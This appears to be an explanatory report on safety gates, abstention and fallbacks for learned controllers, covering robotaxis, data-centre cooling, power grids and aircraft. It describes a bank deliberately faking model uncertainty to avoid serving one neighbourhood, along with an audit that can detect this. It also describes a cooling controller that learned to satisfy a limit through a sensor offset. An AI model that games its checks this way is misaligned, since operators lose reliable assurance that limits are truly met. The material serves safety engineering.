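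*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that one stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another blocked a fire crew. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Stanford CIS, a research center on law and technology, pointed out that some robotaxis also blocked one another. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

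Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. This is enough when requests are rare and unrelated. But a power cut changes conditions for every car in the area, so their requests arrive together.

Suppose a fleet of 500 cars has ten assistants, who can each answer one request a minute, and each car asks for help once in 100 minutes of driving. The assistants receive five requests a minute on average, half of what they can handle. If the cars ask independently, more than ten requests arrive in only about one minute out of 70, and the resulting queue is short and soon clears.

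Now suppose an outage makes each car send a request once every ten minutes. The 500 cars send 50 requests a minute, and the queue at first grows by 40 cars a minute. Waiting cars don't send new requests, so the queue levels off when 100 cars are moving and 400 are stopped, each for about 40 minutes. Certifying a minimum coverage wouldn't prevent this, because coverage is an average over cases and doesn't show whether abstentions come one at a time or all at once.

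Accounts of the causes differ. According to Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told reporters that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* also attributes it to a loss of cellular service, which Waymo's filing does not mention. More assistants would not have helped any cars that lost their connection.

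Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. At a hearing in March 2026, a Waymo director said that cars in such a region no longer need to contact an assistant at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In effect, this loosens the threshold for every car in the region. Chow's rule supports a change in this direction, because a longer queue raises the penalty for abstaining. But the cars now cross without an assistant's check, so the change is an improvement only if they handle dark intersections well enough on their own.

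The change deals with one cause of simultaneous requests, but some people have asked for protection against emergencies in general. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and exercises to test them. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the robotics researcher Missy Cummings calls for mandatory backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure.

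In November 2026, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco and several Waymo cars got stuck again. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that the company paused its service there. Days later, with more storms forecast, it paused rides in the whole Bay Area in advance, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Pausing in advance is also a fallback, and it is safer than stopping in the street because the cars can park first. But it leaves passengers without a ride and works only when someone can predict the trouble.

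### Abstention as an excuse

An institution can also make a model abstain on purpose to avoid serving certain people. Suppose a bank's model approves most loans within minutes and sends uncertain applications to a manual review that takes weeks. The bank could dishonestly make the model appear uncertain about applicants from one neighborhood. Many of them would give up or borrow elsewhere without the bank having to reject them, and an audit of the model's accuracy would find nothing wrong.

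Rabanser, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, showed that such an attack is practical and proposed an audit with two parts.

One part of the audit is a calibration check on a set of reference cases. If the model assigns 60% confidence to its answers for one neighborhood but gets 95% of them right, the auditor can ask why. The other part prevents the bank from reporting false confidence values to the auditor. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The bank proves that the values came from the model it actually uses, without revealing the model.

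The audit can detect the attack only if the reference cases include enough people from the targeted group. It also can't show whether real uncertainty has an unfair cause, such as a lack of training data on one neighborhood. In that case, the model's confidence could match its accuracy perfectly, and the applicants would still wait for weeks. To detect such delays, a regulator would have to compare how often the gate withholds decisions for each group, how long the reviews take and how they end.

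## Use in industrial plants, power grids and aircraft

Several companies have let learned models run real cooling plants, with limits and uncertainty checks on each command. Researchers have tested learned models for power grid dispatch mainly on simulated networks. Aircraft engineers pair functions they can't verify with a monitor and a backup, and a few learned controllers have flown with these safeguards.

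### Google's data centers

In 2016, Google developed a system that recommended cooling settings for its data centres, which operators applied by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the 2018 version, in which a model sends settings to the plant directly. Every five minutes, the program reads thousands of sensors and predicts how much energy different combinations of settings would use. It picks the combination with the lowest predicted use among those that meet its constraints.

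An action has to pass three checks before it reaches the equipment. The program first drops every action in which it has low confidence. It then compares the best remaining action with a list of limits written by the operators. Finally, the plant's own control system tests the action against a second set of limits. If the system violates a constraint anyway, it switches to a neutral state. The conventional rules are the fallback, and operators can return to them at any time. The handover is gradual to avoid sudden changes in the plant.

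The controller used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the historical baseline when it started and about 30% less after nine months. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more training data. They also kept the controller within a narrower range than they expected to allow later, giving up some savings for safety. They don't report violations or how often the checks rejected an action, so the results don't show how much the gate did to prevent violations.

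### Two commercial buildings

The follow-up study, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), is much more informative. Working with the equipment maker Trane, the researchers tested a similar controller at two sites. One plant cooled several university buildings, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

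The controller chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. It had to respect 59 constraints on the settings themselves, which a program can check exactly, and 24 on what the sensors would read afterwards, which it can only predict. Each decision took four steps:

1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of settings that meet all 59 constraints.
2. Have ten networks, trained from different random starting points, predict the energy use and the most extreme reading of each constrained sensor over the next 15 minutes.
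3. Discard a combination if the average prediction for any sensor, plus one standard deviation of the ten predictions, exceeds its limit.
4. Choose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding one standard deviation to that prediction too. In 5% of decisions, choose a promising but uncertain combination instead, to collect new data.

Suppose chilled water must stay at or below 45°F. A combination with an average prediction of 44.2°F and a standard deviation of 0.5°F passes, because the sum is 44.7°F. One with an average of 44.6°F and a standard deviation of 0.6°F fails, because the sum is 45.2°F, although the average alone is within the limit. The constraint tightens as uncertainty grows, and it is applied by masking rather than projection.

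One standard deviation is a small margin. If prediction errors followed a normal distribution with that standard deviation, a combination that only just passed would break the limit 16% of the time. The networks may also share errors that their disagreement doesn't reveal. The program will often choose combinations close to a limit, because it searches for low energy use and warmer water takes less energy to make.

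The old rule-based controller took over if no combination remained, if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance, or if either company's engineers disliked its recommendations. After a manual shutdown, someone at Trane had to switch the learned controller back on.

At each site, the two controllers ran on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller saved 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The old controller had been tuned beforehand, so savings might be larger at an average plant.

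The learned controller violated the sensor limits about as often as the old one did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers violated them. The experiment showed savings without a clear loss of safety, which is a weaker result than zero violations. It also didn't show which safeguards mattered, because three months was too short, with the weather changing, to test the controller with each safeguard removed.

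### Two failures that disagreement could miss

Early versions of the networks ignored the settings and predicted everything from the state of the plant. The old controller had rarely varied some of its settings, so the networks could predict its data well without learning what those settings did. A gate is useless with such networks, because they give nearly the same forecast for every combination of settings. Ten networks that all ignore the settings may also agree closely with one another.

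Luo and colleagues found the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. For example, running two chillers (the machines that cool the water) when one is enough should raise energy use. They then cut the sensor inputs from 176 to 50, used different inputs for different predictions, and trained only on data from the learned controller's operation, leaving out about ten times as much data from the old controller.

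The other problem is that sensors can be wrong. At one point, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main pipe, where the 45°F limit applied. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which gave a reading of 45°F on the main pipe. Luo and colleagues count this as a clever correction, which it was if the main sensor was accurate. If that sensor read 2°F too low, the water was at 47°F, and a check that used the same sensor would have missed the violation.

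### Cooling controllers since then

The later history of these two systems is unclear. *How Google's data centers are bending the efficiency curve*, sponsored content published by Latitude Media, mentions AI models that fine-tune cooling at Google but doesn't say whether they descend from the 2018 controller. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* reports that in 2025 the company's data centers used 0.09 units of energy on overhead, such as cooling and power distribution, for every unit used for computing, but it doesn't attribute any of this efficiency to the controller.

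*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the building controller's use as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. Trane has since bought BrainBox AI, and BetaKit's *Trane and BrainBox AI open Montréal lab to cut energy waste* reports that their joint network covers more than 68,000 buildings. The survey also does not count Google's data-center system as reinforcement learning, citing the lack of a public primary source. Luo and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, Google and Trane, describe that system's algorithm as similar to their own, which seems to me fairly good evidence that it was reinforcement learning.

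In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhan, Zhu and colleagues ran a reinforcement-learning controller in a commercial data center for a total of 2,000 hours. It set the fan speeds and water valves of the air-cooling units, saved 14–21% of the cooling energy and violated no safety limit. The training reward includes a temperature penalty that is almost zero a few degrees below the limit and rises by about one unit per degree above it.

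That is a soft constraint, and Schoellig and colleagues list no intrinsic guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning, even when it learns from recorded data. The evidence for safety then comes mostly from the operating record. If violations occur independently at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without a violation rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one every 670 hours (four weeks).

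Correcting actions at run time also seems to work better in this field than penalizing violations during training. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, describes a controller that first learned to imitate an existing controller and then had its actions corrected. It had far fewer temperature violations than a controller trained with penalties in the reward, and still saved substantial power.

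Phaidra (2026), a company that sells such controllers, reports a live test on liquid-cooled AI servers. Conventional controllers respond only after the coolant warms up, which delays them by three to five minutes. Phaidra's controller responds to the servers' power draw instead, within ten seconds. According to the company, temperature overshoots were 75–80% smaller than with a well-tuned conventional controller, and the cloud provider CoreWeave is extending the system across its liquid-cooled fleet.

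Phaidra says operators can now run warmer water and save chiller energy. But this uses up the margin that the conventional controller needed. If the learned controller hands back control just as the servers' load jumps, the conventional controller will still take minutes to respond, and it will start from warmer water. An operator who raises the temperature should first test whether the conventional controller can handle such a jump at the new setting.

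### How much the savings figures mean

Reported savings from different plants are hard to compare. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that these figures may give operators little idea of what they could save at their own sites. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that the best-known figure, Google's 40% from 2016, drew criticism for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

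Cooling is also only part of the electricity bill, so a percentage cut in cooling energy lowers the bill by a smaller percentage. Even if all of Google's overhead were cooling, a further 30% cut would lower its data centers' total energy use by only 2.5%. At the industry average of 0.54 units of overhead, the same cut could save up to 10.5%.

Checks also reduce the savings. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) estimated from a year of records how much energy better settings would have saved. The practical upper bound was 82.1 megawatt-hours, but the changes that passed a set of review filters would have saved only 13.4, about a sixth. These are estimates for changes nobody made, but they suggest that the strictness of the checks can matter more to the savings than the quality of the model.

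### Which grid constraints are linear

Economic dispatch has linear constraints, partly because it uses a simplified model of the grid, so projection is straightforward. A solution to the fuller problem, optimal power flow, must also specify voltages and obey the physics of alternating current.

| Constraint | Form |
|---|---|
| Each generator stays within its limits | Linear |
| Production equals demand, ignoring losses | Linear |
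| Line limits in the simplified model | Linear |
| Line limits on real and reactive power together | Curved but convex |
| The equations linking power to voltages and their phase angles | Curved and not convex |

Reactive power flows back and forth without doing useful work but still loads the line. The last row is the hardest to handle. With fixed voltages and no losses, the power on a line is a constant times the sine of the phase angle between its ends. If the constant is 500 megawatts, an angle of 0 gives no power and an angle of 1 radian gives 421 megawatts. The midpoint between these two points is 0.5 radians and 210 megawatts, but the line would actually carry 240 megawatts at that angle, so the midpoint is not permitted. Because the permitted points lie on a curve, projection no longer guarantees that the error can't grow.

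A plan repaired in the simplified model can therefore still fail on the real grid. For example, the plan (60, 40) meets a demand of 100 megawatts with the first generator at its limit. If the lines lose 3 megawatts as heat, some generator has to make up the difference, and if the first one does, it must produce 63 megawatts and exceeds its limit. Operators can add an estimate of the losses to the demand, but then the guarantee depends on the estimate.

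The alternative is to have the neural network predict some quantities and then solve the full equations for the rest, as Donti and colleagues do for a 57-node grid and Zhu and colleagues do for local grids with solar power. The result satisfies these equations to within the solver's tolerance, provided the program has correct data on which lines are connected. Before the August 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada, one operator's monitoring software failed to produce a usable estimate of the grid's state because its data did not show that a line was out of service.

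A plan that meets every constraint may also leave no room for a breakdown. Suppose two identical power lines, each limited to 60 megawatts, carry 50 each. If one fails, the other has to carry 100. Operators therefore plan for the loss of any single component. With 1,000 lines, checking every line after each possible line failure requires about a million constraints. These can still be linear, but they far outnumber the outputs, so HardNet's one-step formula doesn't apply and a program has to search for the nearest point that satisfies them.

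Recent results on large networks are encouraging within these limits. The dispatch system of Klamkin and colleagues, which falls back on a classical solver when a plan may cost too much, was fast on a model of the European grid but solves only the linear problem. The method of Zhu and colleagues handles the nonlinear equations, but its larger test grid had only 129 nodes. Both were tested in simulation. Planning studies are the natural first use, because a bad plan there wastes an analyst's time but doesn't cause a power cut.

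### Bounding an unverified function in flight

For the most critical aircraft software, developers have to trace the code to written requirements and show that their tests exercise every decision in it. A neural network's code is mostly multiplication and contains few decisions, so tests can cover all of it without showing what outputs the learned weights will produce in an unfamiliar situation.

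ASTM F3269, an industry practice first published in 2017 and revised in 2021, applies run-time assurance to aircraft, using the same arrangement as the Simplex architecture. Engineers can then apply the strictest verification mainly to the monitor, the switch and the backup, which are simpler than the function they guard against.

The US Air Force has used a system of this type in its F-16 fighters since 2014, although the system has no learned component and the pilot takes the place of the unverified function. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, perhaps because they have lost consciousness, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

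Learned controllers have flown on the X-62A, an F-16 modified for research. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the US defense research agency DARPA and the Air Force made 21 test flights with it, and in some of them a learned controller flew mock combat against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the controller off, but DARPA reported that they never had to. A small drone or an air taxi without a pilot wouldn't have this final safeguard.

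Monitoring is harder when the learned component handles perception. Researchers have studied run-time assurance using Boeing's TaxiNet, a network that estimates from a camera image how far an aircraft is from the runway center line and which way it is pointing. A monitor that relies on TaxiNet's own estimate will not detect errors in that estimate, so it needs another source of position, such as satellite navigation. In practice this second source can be less accurate than one used for steering, because it only has to show that the aircraft is still on the pavement. Satellite navigation accurate and available enough to keep the aircraft on the runway by itself would reduce the need for the camera.

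Aviation regulators are introducing guidance on AI in stages. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance in 2024 for systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and left more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025, it proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration separates models fixed before use from models that keep learning in service, and plans to start with the fixed ones. Gates suit fixed models because a threshold certified for one version of a model doesn't carry over to another.

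### What the law and safety standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It names technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this. It does not prescribe projection, a gate or any particular error rate.

Whether a system counts as high-risk under the Act depends on what it is used for. The Act's list includes safety components in the supply of electricity and in critical digital infrastructure, and its preamble gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing center. A learned model whose task is to prevent overheating would probably qualify as a safety component, but a cooling controller that only saves energy might not. The Act leaves detailed requirements for aircraft to aviation law, which has to take the Act's provisions on high-risk systems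 into account.

As adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2, 2026 as the date for high-risk uses on its list, such as electricity supply, and August 2, 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest. The amended text of the Act, not the 2024 version, is therefore the one to use when planning around a date.

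Functional-safety standards are more quantitative. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels of strictness. For a safety function in continuous use, even the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Proving this with 95% confidence from operation alone would take about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a failure. Zhan and colleagues' 2,000 hours are less than 1% of that.

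A gate certified to release at most 5% wrong outputs falls far short of this standard. It can still be useful in a plant whose safety depends on something simpler, such as a switch that starts emergency cooling at a fixed temperature. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, discusses this arrangement, in which a conventional safety function supervises an AI system. Because the report is guidance and not a standard, certifiers can't test products for compliance with it.

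### Evidence for an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A projection or a gate can provide several kinds of that evidence.

The code is the easiest part to verify. A program that clips 12 settings to their limits is short enough to review line by line, and testers can try every boundary. A general optimization solver is much longer, so it may be simpler to leave it unverified and check its answer with a few lines of separate code, which add up the outputs and compare them with the limits. If the check fails, the system uses the fallback.

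The worst-case run time matters as well as the average. The building controller, for example, had to decide within one minute of receiving its readings. A solver that runs a fixed number of passes has a predictable run time but may leave a small constraint violation, while one that runs until the violation is small enough may finish late. An engineer has to specify what happens in either case and show, by measurement or analysis, that the fallback's command is ready before the deadline.

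A check's independence from the model depends partly on its design. Google's last check ran in the plant's own control system, so a bug in the cloud program could not disable it. But two checks that use the same faulty thermometer will produce the same error. An assurance case should list the sensors, power supplies and software libraries that the model and its monitor share, because a fault in any of them could make both fail at once.

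The main evidence for a gate is its calibration record, which lists the model, the cases, the number of errors, the threshold and the risk budget. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day, so a certificate for one day's networks would not cover the next day's. Recalibrating daily would be hard, because a day provides only 288 new readings at five-minute intervals, and readings so close together are far from independent. A plant that wants a certified gate may have to retrain less often.

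Shadow operation can supply some of the missing records. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes putting a controller through simulation and hardware tests, then running it in a real data center with its commands logged but not carried out. Operators can compare these commands with those of the existing controller at no risk to the plant. The log shows how often the gate would have intervened, but not what effects the commands would have had. Operators can observe those effects only in the last stage, when they gradually hand over control to the new controller.

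None of this evidence shows that the list of constraints is complete. Luo and colleagues found that building managers, who had never had to write their requirements as formulas, could easily say whether a situation was unacceptable but struggled to list all such situations in advance. Some of their rules contradicted each other and left the controller with no permitted action. Others forbade settings that the old controller had been using.

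Engineers found both kinds of mistake because the controller ran out of options or performed worse than the old one. A missing constraint doesn't cause these problems, because it gives the controller more freedom. Energy use may even look better until the controller chooses a setting that nobody thought to forbid.
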